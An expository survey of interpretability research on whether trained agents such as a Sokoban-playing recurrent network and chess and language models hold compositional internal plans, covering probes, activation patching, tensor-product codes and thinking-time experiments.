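# Do trained agents represent plans as compositional structures? How interpretability methods test it

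## Trained agents, plans and the activations inside them

A trained agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, using a method it acquired through training. Some trained agents steer characters through mazes, some play chess, and some are language models that operate a computer. Most now rely on a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable constants called weights. Developers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

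Researchers have found information inside some of these networks about moves that the agent will make only many steps later. This information could be a plan, a sequence of possible future actions that the agent holds internally before carrying it out, and the plan could consist of reusable steps in a definite order. The information could also be a by-product that correlates with later behaviour but has little to do with how the agent chooses its actions. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, tries to determine which it is.

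Researchers mostly give practical reasons for this work. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a self-driving car that is about to run a red light to save time. Anyone who could predict this in advance could step in. Sharkey and colleagues point out that any set of behavioural tests is finite, so the tests can miss a fault that appears only in unforeseen circumstances. They argue that predicting what a system will do in new situations is hard, and arguably impossible, without understanding its internals. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, worry that a network that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning may have picked up a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Knowing how it plans could help people notice this.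 Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, suggest that knowing whether networks learn procedures such as look-ahead, or only large collections of rules of thumb, might help people anticipate what future networks will be able to do.

### Training, and what it leaves inside the network

Many of the agents in this literature learned by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. At each time step *t* the network receives an observation and produces a policy, that is, a probability for every available action. The agent takes one of the actions and the environment returns a reward, a number R_t. Training then shifts the weights so as to raise the expected return,

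G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …,

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Because the return includes rewards that arrive much later, training favours moves that pay off later. It does not prescribe how the network should find such moves.

In model-based reinforcement learning, the designers give the agent a model of its environment, or a separate module that learns one, and the agent uses the model to predict where its actions would lead. The game-playing system MuZero, for instance, simulates many continuations inside a learned model and takes the move that its search visited most often. A model-free agent is given no model or search procedure. It has only observations, actions and rewards, and whatever its weights learn to compute. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that the location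 of the model in a model-based agent is known because the designers put it there, then discusses reports of map-like representations in model-free agents that learned to navigate. A model-free agent may therefore also contain something like a model, but researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out.

The agent's network turns an observation into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and so on until it produces the policy. Each stage is a layer, and the numbers are called activations. Because the weights are fixed after training and the activations are recomputed for every input, anything the agent represents about the current board or its own next moves must be in the activations.

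Two kinds of network matter most here, and they differ in where they could hold a plan. A recurrent network carries some of its activations, called the recurrent state, from one time step to the next, so a plan could persist there while the agent acts on it. The most closely studied agent in this field, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, has such a state. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, divides its input into positions and keeps a running vector at each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The positions are words or pieces of words in a language model, and the 64 squares of the board in the chess network Leela, which Jenner and colleagues examined. The network processes one board at a time and carries nothing over to the next, so any looking ahead has to happen within a single pass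 through its layers.

### Reacting, recognising and planning

Suppose an agent moves on a five-by-five board. It starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the exit is in the top row, one square to the left of the middle. A wall fills the three central squares of the third row, leaving a gap at either end. The exit is seven moves away through the left gap and nine through the right.

The simplest agent reacts to the current state. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, defines this "single-step greedy policy" as taking the action *a* in state *s* that has the highest value of r̂(s, a, T(s, a)), where T(s, a) is the state that *a* leads to and r̂ is a score for that one step. If the score is closeness to the exit and a wall stands between the agent and the exit, the agent walks up to the wall and gets stuck, because every way around it begins with a step away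 from the exit.

A second agent was trained on thousands of boards and has learned a routine for this one. When it sees a wall of this shape with a gap on the left, it goes left twice, up four times and right once. This looks like foresight, and on familiar boards it works just as well. Jenner and colleagues give a similar example from chess. Because knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, are often good moves, a network could learn to play them just by recognizing their geometric pattern, without working out what happens next.

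If we add one more wall square directly behind the left gap, the cue for the second agent's routine is still there, so it walks into a dead end. A third agent considers the left-hand route, predicts that it will end at the new wall, and goes right instead. This is planning in the ordinary sense. But a large enough stock of routines could include one for this board too, and then the two agents would again behave alike.

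How much that matters depends on the definition of planning. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) defined it by its effects. They noted that many definitions require explicit deliberation with a model, and questioned whether a definition should exclude a network trained to imitate such a process almost perfectly. They instead tested for three abilities that a planner should have, which were generalising to new situations with relative ease, learning from relatively little data, and doing better when given extra time to think. Their model-free agent showed all three.

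Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, accept those results but object that mechanisms other than planning might produce the same behaviour. Their own definition therefore concerns what happens inside. An agent plans, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

1. it forms plans, which are sequences of potential future actions;
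2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. these plans influence it when it acts.

The definition covers planning at the moment of decision and excludes the use of a model during training. It is close to older definitions. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have described it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Bush and colleagues still require the agent to predict consequences, and drop only the requirement, usual in reinforcement learning, that the predictions come from an explicit model of the world.

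On the five-by-five board, it is mainly the second condition that distinguishes a planner from the agent with the routine. That agent may well hold all seven moves internally before it starts, and they certainly guide what it does, so it could meet the first and third conditions. But it makes no prediction that could have counted against the route. The second condition is also the hardest to test, and not everyone requires it when they use the word "plan". Taufeeque and colleagues call any sequence of future actions a plan, and keep the word "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found strong evidence of a plan in a Sokoban network of the same design as the one Bush and colleagues studied, but concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense. It seems safest to follow them in using "plan" for the sequence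 alone, and to require separate evidence of evaluation.

### Four ways to examine an activation

The board also serves to introduce the methods.

Researchers can probe the network by letting the agent play several thousand boards, recording its activations before the first move, and labeling each recording with the gap the agent later went through. They then train a probe, which is a small and often linear classifier, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on boards it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the route.

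Activation patching uses two boards, here one with the extra wall square behind the left gap and one without. The experimenter runs the network on the open board but overwrites one activation with its value from the blocked board. If the agent now sets off to the right, that activation held something the choice depended on. Jenner and colleagues patch in this direction. Other studies, such as *Negative Before Positive* (2026), do the reverse, copying activations from the unaltered input into a run on the altered one to see whether the original behaviour returns.

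Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. If the agent can no longer get round the wall, it needed that component, or at least could not function with a zero in its place. Such interventions can put a network in a state that never occurred in training, and it may then fail for reasons unrelated to what the component normally does.

Plan editing starts from a successful probe. On a board where the left route is shorter, researchers change the activations so that the probe's output switches to "right gap", then check whether the agent walks the nine-move route. The edit succeeds only if the agent's later moves, as well as its first, fit the new plan.

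### Present, used, built from parts

Researchers can use these tools to ask three questions about an agent's future moves. Do the activations contain information about the moves? Does the agent use that information to choose its actions? Is the information built from parts, with steps that can recur in other plans? Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions and claiming to have answered another.

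Probes can provide evidence that a plan is present in an agent's activations, but even on that question a high score can mislead. The layout of the board determines the best route, so a powerful enough probe could compute the route from an activation that describes only the walls. The same problem arises with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves without ever seeing a board. Researchers recovered the full board state from its activations using nonlinear probes, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probes computed the board rather than the model. Editing the internal board provided further evidence that the model did represent it, because the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

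Chung and colleagues trained predictors of an agent's next five actions in Sokoban and counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. Giving the predictor a MuZero agent's simulated plan raised its accuracy from 40% to 87%. Hidden activations helped moderately both for a model-free agent that behaves as if it plans and for IMPALA, a model-free agent that does not. Chung and colleagues write that the activations might contain plans or might just describe the current state in a form that is easier to learn from, and their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

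A network can contain information that plays no part in its output, so decoding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but nobody would say that the model plans them. Because of this limitation, Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, and interventions to confirm them. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models from three families complete rhyming couplets. In all three families, a linear probe could decode information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, but patching the activations there showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on them.

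The third question remains open even when the answer to the other two is yes. Suppose two networks solve the five-by-five board equally well. The first has a separate representation for each step of the route, uses the same one for "up" wherever "up" occurs, and ties each step to its place in the plan, either a time slot or a square on the board. The second has one pattern for the whole left-hand route and an unrelated one for the whole right-hand route. This section calls the first plan code compositional and the second holistic, though exact definitions need more care. A probe can predict the fourth move from either network, since the holistic pattern determines every move in the route. Patching in the other route's activations redirects both networks. But if a board requires a route neither has taken before, the first network could assemble it from steps it already has, while the second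 would need a new pattern. This difference matters a great deal for predicting an agent's behaviour in new situations, and it can't be detected from behaviour on familiar boards.

Patching one step at a time and adding up the effects does not help much either. A step in a compositional code should have the same effect when its neighbours change, which is a claim about combinations of steps. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves how much single patches can miss. If an output is a degree-three polynomial in two patched sites, *x* and *y*, three of the polynomial's ten terms (xy, x²y and xy²) involve both sites, so changing one site at a time cannot detect 30% of the possible terms. With five sites, the figure is 71.4%. The problem also occurs in real networks. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, patching both sites at once made the predicted interaction more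 than ten times as visible.

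## What a compositional plan code is, and why decoding cannot identify one

The classic account of representations built from parts comes from a dispute about the human mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compared two machines that can infer A from "A and B". One writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. The other is a small network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Both machines draw the correct inference, but only the tape's expression for "A and B" physically contains the expression for "A". The network's "A and B" node has no meaningful parts. Its label has parts, but the label is only an annotation on the diagram and has no effect on what the network does.

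Fodor and Pylyshyn count a representation as compositional only if its parts are themselves representations and the system's processes operate on that structure, so that the structure helps cause the behaviour. Spreading a representation over many units is not enough, since a pattern across a thousand units can still stand for one indivisible thing.

Both conditions carry over to plans. The activations for the plan "up, right, right" (URR) have constituents if some part of them stands for "up at step 1" and the same part occurs in the activations for "up, left, left" and every other plan that starts with up. If a researcher finds a pattern that reliably precedes the URR route and labels it "URR", the pattern may have no parts, even though the label has three symbols. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that labels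 for a network's components may not reflect their function if researchers don't check them against what the components compute.

### Binding moves to steps

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a network could meet these conditions only by implementing a conventional symbol-processing machine. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, replied with a general recipe for storing structured objects as patterns of activity. It divides a structure into fillers and roles. In a plan, the fillers are the moves and the roles can be the steps at which they occur. Every move has a vector **m** and every step has a vector **t**. To bind a move to a step, the network multiplies each number in **m** by each number in **t**. The resulting list of products is the tensor product **m** ⊗ **t**, and the representation of a whole plan is the sum of its bindings:

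r(plan) = **m**₁ ⊗ **t**₁ + **m**₂ ⊗ **t**₂ + **m**₃ ⊗ **t**₃

where **m**₁ is the vector of whichever move comes first, and so on. The step vectors preserve the order. Without them the sum would be **m**₁ + **m**₂ + **m**₃, which is the same for URR and RUR.

A move's role could be the number of steps from the start, the number of steps left, the pair of neighbouring moves, or the square on the board where the move takes place. Anyone who says that a plan code is compositional therefore also has to say which roles the moves are bound to.

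In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) found a way to test such claims. They trained recurrent networks to compress a sequence of up to six digits into one vector and then reproduce the sequence from it. Next they fitted tensor products to these vectors under six role schemes, replaced the real vectors with the fitted ones, and counted how often the network's own decoder still produced the right digits. For networks that read from left to right, the decoder succeeded more than 99% of the time when the roles gave each digit's position from both ends, 87% when they gave it only from the left, 11% when they gave it only from the right, and 0% when they gave no position.

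When McCoy and colleagues trained the networks to sort the digits instead, the scheme with no positions reached 89%, about as high as the others, apparently because the networks had discarded an order that the task did not require. An agent that only needs to know which moves are coming could likewise discard their order. In another architecture, none of the six schemes fitted well. A poor fit can therefore mean either that the code has no parts or that the researchers have not thought of the right roles.

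### Measuring how well the parts account for the whole

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, starts from a definition that is standard in linguistics. Let f(x) be the representation of an input x that consists of two parts, a and b. The representations are compositional if there is an operation * such that, for every such input,

f(x) = f(a) * f(b).

Learned representations rarely satisfy this exactly, so Andreas measures how far they are from it. The researcher chooses a distance δ and an operation *, then searches for the vectors for the basic parts that, once combined, come as close as possible to the network's actual representations. If f̂(x) is the best reconstruction of this kind, then the tree reconstruction error is

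TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(x)),

averaged over all inputs. It is zero for every input only if the definition holds exactly. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies a simpler version to phrases in language models. It takes the model's own vectors for the two parts of a phrase, and fits only the function that combines them.

Andreas proves that if every input has a distinct structure and the operation * can be any function, some * brings the error to zero. The function can be a lookup table that lists the right answer for every pair of parts, and by that standard every plan code would be compositional. Researchers therefore have to choose a restricted operation in advance. Addition is a natural choice but ignores order, so for sequences Andreas used θ * θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′, where the matrices A and B treat the earlier and later parts differently.

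Even with a sensible operation, a low error is hard to interpret on its own. Some representations are easier to decompose than others whatever the parts are, so *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the error by the error for randomly assigned parts. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate about objects, with a third of the possible object pairs left out of training. Languages with a lower error lost less performance on the new objects (r = 0.50), but they tended to perform worse overall (r = 0.57). Many of these low-error languages came from speakers with trivial strategies, such as sending the same message every time. An agent with identical activations for every plan would also get a perfect score, so the error means little without evidence that the activations distinguish between plans.

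### Sixty-four plans in four codes

Suppose an agent plans three steps ahead and can move up, down, left or right. It then has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible plans. It could represent them in at least four ways:

- **Holistic code:** 64 units, one for each plan.
- **Count code:** four units, one for each move. Each unit's activation is the number of times the move occurs in the plan.
- **Slot code:** twelve units, in three slots of four. Each slot belongs to one step, and the active unit in it gives the move. This is Smolensky's tensor product with the simplest possible vectors.
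- **Map code:** four units for each square of the board, one for each direction. Each square on the route is marked with the direction in which the agent will leave it.

Real networks are unlikely to devote one unit to each item. Rotating any of these codes would mix all its units together, but it would not change the results below, because a linear probe can weight and add units in any way.

A linear probe for step 1 computes a weighted sum of the units for each of the four moves and picks the move with the highest total. If the probe is trained on all 64 plans, it scores 100% on the holistic code, because it can give each plan's unit a weight for the right first move. It also scores 100% on the slot code, where it only has to copy the first slot, so this score doesn't show whether a code has parts.

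Next, we leave sixteen plans out of training, four starting with each move, and test the probe on them. In the holistic code, each of these plans has a unit that was never active during training, so the probe has learned no weights for it. The probe therefore gives the same answer for all sixteen plans and gets four right, the 25% expected by chance. More data does not help, because a probe trained on 63 plans still has no learned weights for the 64th plan's unit. In the slot code, the probe still scores 100%. Fitted by least squares, it needs only ten training plans, for example UUU and the nine plans that differ from UUU in a single step. The patterns for the other 54 plans are sums and differences of those ten, so the probe gets them right too.

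The same gap appears in real recordings. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys during a task in which the correct response and reward for each image depended on which of two contexts was in effect. The context switched without warning. Shortly after an image appeared, a linear decoder could identify the context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy when it had been trained on every kind of trial. Its accuracy fell to chance on kinds of trial that were missing from its training.

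They found something similar in an artificial network they had trained to classify the handwritten digits 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, and a decoder could read all of them from the network's last hidden layer with nearly perfect accuracy. Only the two splits that the network had learned to report passed the test on left-out digits, so someone who relied on ordinary decoding could have credited the network with 33 further concepts.

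Another test uses arithmetic on the patterns. In the slot code, with U₁ for the unit "up at step 1" and so on,

r(URR) + r(DLL) − r(ULL) = (U₁ + R₂ + R₃) + (D₁ + L₂ + L₃) − (U₁ + L₂ + L₃) = D₁ + R₂ + R₃ = r(DRR).

In the compositional code, the difference between DLL and ULL is "down instead of up at step 1", and adding it to any plan that starts with up gives the matching plan that starts with down. Similarly, Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point near "queen". In the holistic code, adding the difference between DLL and ULL to URR gives a vector with 1 on the units for URR and DLL and −1 on the unit for ULL, which matches no plan. The nearest plans are URR and DLL, while DRR, the matching plan, is no nearer than the 60 unrelated plans.

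Tree reconstruction error leads to the same conclusion. If each move has a separate vector for each step, adding a plan's vectors reconstructs the slot code perfectly. For the holistic code, the best such reconstruction misses 54/64, or 84%, of the patterns' total squared length. Randomly shuffling the plan labels leaves this error unchanged, so the moves account for the holistic patterns no better than arbitrary labels would.

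### Order without slots

The count code also passes the arithmetic test, because one U and two Rs, plus one D and two Ls, minus one U and two Ls, is one D and two Rs. But it gives URR, RUR and RRU the same pattern, and its 64 plans share only 20 patterns. If a wall on its right meant an agent had to go up before going right, the agent could not tell from the pattern which move to make first. Millière notes that averaging the word vectors of a phrase similarly discards the phrase's compositional structure.

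On the count code, a probe for step 1 that always predicts the most frequent move in the plan is still right for 36 of the 64 plans, or 56%, more than twice the chance rate. An above-chance score for a future step therefore does not show that the network represents when the step will happen.

The map code has no time slots either, but it preserves order in most cases. For URR, the agent's own square has an arrow pointing up, and the square above it and the next square to the right both have arrows pointing right. No unit encodes which arrow comes first, but following the arrows from the agent's square recovers the order. In Smolensky's terms, this is still a sum of fillers bound to roles, with squares rather than time slots as the roles.

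This code fails the arithmetic test above because the plans in that test pass through different squares, so most of the arrows do not cancel. It passes when the routes meet. For example, URR, RUU, URU and RUR all go through the square diagonally up and to the right of the start, and r(URR) + r(RUU) − r(URU) equals r(RUR). Before concluding that a network has a holistic code, researchers should check that their test did not assume the wrong kind of binding. In a map, a probe for "the direction in which the agent will leave this square" would work well, but a probe for "the move at step 4" may have no fixed place to read.

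The map fails when a route leaves the same square twice in different directions. In the plan UDR, the agent goes up, comes back down, and then goes right, so its starting square needs both an up arrow and a right arrow. Twelve of the 64 plans have this problem. On longer routes, the arrows may not show the order of the moves. If the agent walks around two loops that start and end on the same square, the arrows are the same whichever loop comes first. Sokoban players often have to walk back over their own path, so a network that used such a map would need another mechanism for these cases.

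### Predictions that separate the codes

The codes differ most clearly on four kinds of test.

| Test | Holistic | Counts | Slots | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode step 1 in plans left out of training | Chance | Only a guess from the totals | Succeeds | Succeeds, from the arrow on the agent's square |
| Change step 1 of URR from up to down | No separate part to change | D, R and R in no particular order | DRR | Down, then a square with no arrow |
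| Handle a move that never occurred at step 3 in training | Fails | Succeeds, as there are no steps | Depends on whether the slots share a mechanism | Succeeds if the square has had that arrow before |
| Tell URR from RUR | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but not all routes that cross themselves |

The single-step edit bears most directly on Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition, because it shows whether the agent uses the parts. In the slot code, changing the first step leaves the other two unchanged, so the agent should go down, right and right. In the map code, the same change sends the agent to a square off its original route, where the two old arrows pointing right don't apply and it has to work out a new continuation. To test these predictions, researchers can write down what the agent should do under each code, then perform an interchange intervention, which copies in the activations for one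 step from another run.

Reuse across positions is a stricter requirement than reuse across plans. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised a proposal to represent "John loves Mary" as a set of features such as "John-subject" and "Mary-object", because "Mary-object" and "Mary-subject" would then have nothing in common except their spelling. The slot code is open to the same criticism. "Right at step 2" and "right at step 3" each recur in sixteen plans, but they are separate units. They count as the same move only if the rest of the network treats them alike, for instance by applying the same weights to every slot. The agent might then be able to use a move at step 3 that it had planned only at steps 1 and 2. If the network instead processes each slot separately, the agent would have to learn the move again for each one.

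Held-out tests can also fail on a code that is perfectly compositional. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. The slot code has this property. For example, URR and DRR agree on two steps, so multiplying their patterns unit by unit and adding up the results gives a similarity of 2. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that a simple readout of such a representation responds to a new input with a sum of values, one for each component or combination of components it shares with some training input. Whether this sum gives the right answer depends on the training data.

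One problem they identify is shortcut bias, in which the readout relies on a correlation that holds only in the training data. Suppose a probe for step 1 is trained only on UUU, DDD, LLL and RRR. All three slots predict the first move equally well, so a least-squares probe gives them equal weight and in effect takes a majority vote. For URR, it predicts "right" even though the first move is up. Of the 60 unseen plans, it gets 24 right and 12 wrong, and the other 24 end in a tie. These failures come entirely from the choice of training plans, since the slot code is intact throughout. Successful decoding also needs controls, because the probe may have computed the route itself.

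The other problem, memorization leak, occurs when a readout stores part of the answer under the exact combinations it saw in training, so that part is missing for new combinations. This can happen when a representation has units for whole combinations as well as for single components, as many real codes seem to. In Bernardi and colleagues' recordings from just before an image appeared, decoders for the context and reward of the previous trial generalised to new kinds of trial in all three brain areas examined. But a decoder could also read most of the 35 possible groupings of the trials, including arbitrary ones, which is more than a code made purely of separate factors would have allowed.

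The mixture can also change with training. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons that distinguished two contexts with one set of stimuli tended not to do so with another set early in learning (r = −0.15, not significant). By the end of learning, the same neurons' preferences carried over between the sets (r = 0.37). Two checkpoints of the same agent could therefore give different results. Results could also differ between steps of the same plan. For example, a network might store its next move separately but store each familiar corridor as a single pattern. A probe would then pass the held-out test at step 1 and fail it at step 5.

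## Choosing an agent and a task in which planning can be detected

All of these tests need an agent with plans to detect. If its task never rewards looking ahead, a search through its activations will probably find nothing, and that result will be weak evidence about other agents. The search may also find something that only resembles a plan if simple rules are enough for the task. Much of the research on trained agents uses one puzzle, Sokoban, and one network design that plays it well.

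### A puzzle that punishes mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The version in this research has an eight-by-eight playing area with four boxes and four targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If the corner is not a target, the level is lost. Guez and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.01 for every step.

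If an agent can undo its mistakes, it can reach its goal by trial and error, so its success is little evidence of foresight. In Sokoban, however, an early push may irreversibly block a corridor that the agent needs thirty moves later. There is also no known fast method for solving the puzzle in general. It is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

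Sokoban levels often have several solutions, which is one reason Chung and colleagues gave for choosing the game. When two routes work, predicting the agent's path requires knowing which route it prefers as well as the layout. Routes of different lengths are also useful in experiments that edit an agent's plan, because an agent that normally takes the short route is unlikely to take the long one by accident. For these experiments, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with two routes for the agent and 25 with two routes for a box, all by hand, then expanded each set to 200 by reflecting and rotating the levels.

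Researchers also need labels for the agent's future moves. In Sokoban, a program can generate them from a recording of a finished episode. For every square at every moment, it notes the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off that square, or that the agent never did. The labels describe what this agent did, including its mistakes, rather than what an ideal player would have done.

The hardest requirement is to find positions that shallow rules get wrong. Guez and colleagues used weaker networks to filter for them. They first trained a small agent and wiped its memory before every move, so that it could not carry a plan from one move to the next. It still solved about 95% of ordinary levels, which shows how far an agent can get without a lasting plan. They then generated new levels and built a "medium" set from those the small agent failed to solve in ten attempts. For the "hard"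 set, they took 3,332 further medium levels that a stronger agent had also failed to solve in ten attempts. Jenner and colleagues later chose their chess puzzles in a similar way. This kind of filter removes positions that one particular network solves easily, but a better set of rules might still solve the rest.

### How the DRC network computes a move

Guez and colleagues called their design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick.

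The network's encoder first produces 32 numbers for each square of the board. In Bush and colleagues' version, the encoder receives an eight-by-eight grid of squares, each one of seven types, such as wall, box or empty target. All three recurrent layers then receive the encoded board.

Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a recurrent unit that keeps its memory in the shape of a grid. It has a cell state *c*, which serves as its memory, and an output *h*, both with 32 numbers for each square. At every tick, the layer updates them as follows:

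c_new = f ⊙ c_old + i ⊙ u

h_new = o ⊙ tanh(c_new)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and *u* is the new content the layer could store. The gates *f*, *i* and *o* are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much of the result appears in the output. The layer computes *u* and the gates from the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer instead receives the top layer's output from the previous tick.

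These computations are convolutions with 3 × 3 filters, so the values for a square depend on that square and its eight neighbours, and the same filters are used across the whole board. Information can therefore spread by one square per layer update, or up to nine squares in the nine updates before a move. Another connection, "pool-and-inject", gives every square a summary of the whole grid, but without the locations of things.

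If F stands for one tick through all three layers, i_t for the encoded board and s_t for the combined state of the layers, the computation for one time step is

s_t = F(F(F(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).

A small ordinary network then uses the top layer's final output and the encoded board to compute a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The recurrent state carries over to the next move. On an eight-by-eight board, it has 12,288 numbers, 192 for each square, so a researcher studying what the network represents about one square can start with that square's 192 numbers.

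In Guez and colleagues' experiments, the DRC solved 99% of unseen ordinary levels after a billion training steps, although it contains no simulator or search procedure. I2A, a network with a built-in learned simulator, solved 84%, and a network whose layers imitate a classical planning algorithm solved 56%. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

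Those results are from 2019 and no longer reflect what AI can do. The network has remained useful because it is small, with about 1.29 million weights, and because later researchers could analyze its internal workings. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), for example, traced its plans to particular channels of the recurrent state. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used it to test automated research. They gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' results. The agents rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average, and did better at decoding the network's activations than at intervening on them.

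### Thinking time and pacing

If an agent works out a plan before acting, more time should help it. Guez and colleagues tested this by forcing trained networks to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the recurrent layers kept running. For five networks tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, the share of levels solved rose by about 5%. A recurrent network with the same kind of memory but no grid layout did not improve, so recurrence alone does not explain the gain.

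Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a net gain of 4.7% from six such "thinking steps". The network solved 6.87% of levels only with the extra steps and 2.23% only without them. The success rate dropped slightly beyond sixteen steps.

The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing premature pushes. In levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. In one of these levels, it blocked a second box's path by pushing the first towards its target. With thinking time, it moved the boxes in a different order and left the path open. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions.

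Taufeeque and colleagues then noticed that the network sometimes makes time for itself. It walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, although every step costs it reward. They found 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They call the behaviour "pacing" and tested in several ways whether it serves the same purpose as thinking time:

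- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the network was about to begin a cycle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.
- They retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper they made it, the more often the network stood still, while the total number of steps spent waiting or going in circles stayed roughly constant.
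- The plan that a probe could decode was worse than usual at the start of a cycle and improved faster during it, by 0.96 points per step on a 100-point accuracy score, compared with 0.60 points at similar times outside cycles.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary for general readers, that 82% of cycles disappeared when they made the network wait just before starting one. Some of the remaining cycles are probably accidents. The retraining result is slightly harder to interpret than the others because the retrained networks differed in skill, solving between 60% and 70% of levels. Still, the four results fit together well and would be hard to explain if pacing were only a leftover from poor training.

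The effect also depends on when in training researchers measure it. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, found that the benefit of thinking time emerges early in training and then slowly fades on easier levels. Most of it appears within the first 70 million steps, out of about two billion in Taufeeque and colleagues' training run. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the network later gets better at recognising when it needs to pace, so forced waiting adds less. An agent can therefore show a smaller effect because it has become more skilled.

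### What more computation does not settle

A procedure can produce better results with more time without considering any plans. One way to solve a maze on paper is to shade in every dead end, then every square that has become a dead end as a result, and so on until only the route remains. Each round removes more false turnings, but longer dead ends take more rounds, so someone who stops early may still walk into one. The procedure never represents or compares sequences of moves.

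A DRC could easily learn something similar, because its filters pass information between neighbouring squares and apply the same rule at every tick. Thinking steps would then add rounds of shading. This would explain why they raise the success rate, why the levels that need more time have longer solutions, and perhaps even why the agent paces. The finished shading would also leave a route marked on the board, which a probe could find.

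Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs of a conventional search by comparing the network with A*, a standard algorithm that explores possible positions and keeps track of the most promising ones. The number of positions A* had to explore did not correlate with the number of thinking steps the network needed. The network is therefore unlikely to be running a close copy of A*, but it could be searching with different heuristics, or not searching at all. Researchers can't decide between these possibilities from behaviour alone, but they can use behaviour to choose which networks to examine internally and to identify when a network's internal state is likely to be changing.

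### Agents to compare with

A method for detecting plans should find them in an agent that certainly has them and find none in an agent that doesn't. Chung and colleagues came closest to this comparison by training four types of agent on Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly using a learned model of the game, but MuZero uses a search procedure written by its designers, while Thinker learns its own. They classed the DRC as an implicit planner because of its behaviour, and IMPALA, here a convolutional network without memory, as a non-planner.

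The explicit planners are positive controls. MuZero's search produces a sequence of simulated moves, and giving this plan to Chung and colleagues' action predictor more than doubled its accuracy. Even a known plan does not predict behaviour perfectly, since MuZero searches again after every move and may choose a different plan. The predictor receives MuZero's plan as a list of actions and predicted boards, whereas it would have to find any plan in the DRC among thousands of activations. The gap in accuracy between the two agents therefore reflects how readable the plans are as well as whether they exist.

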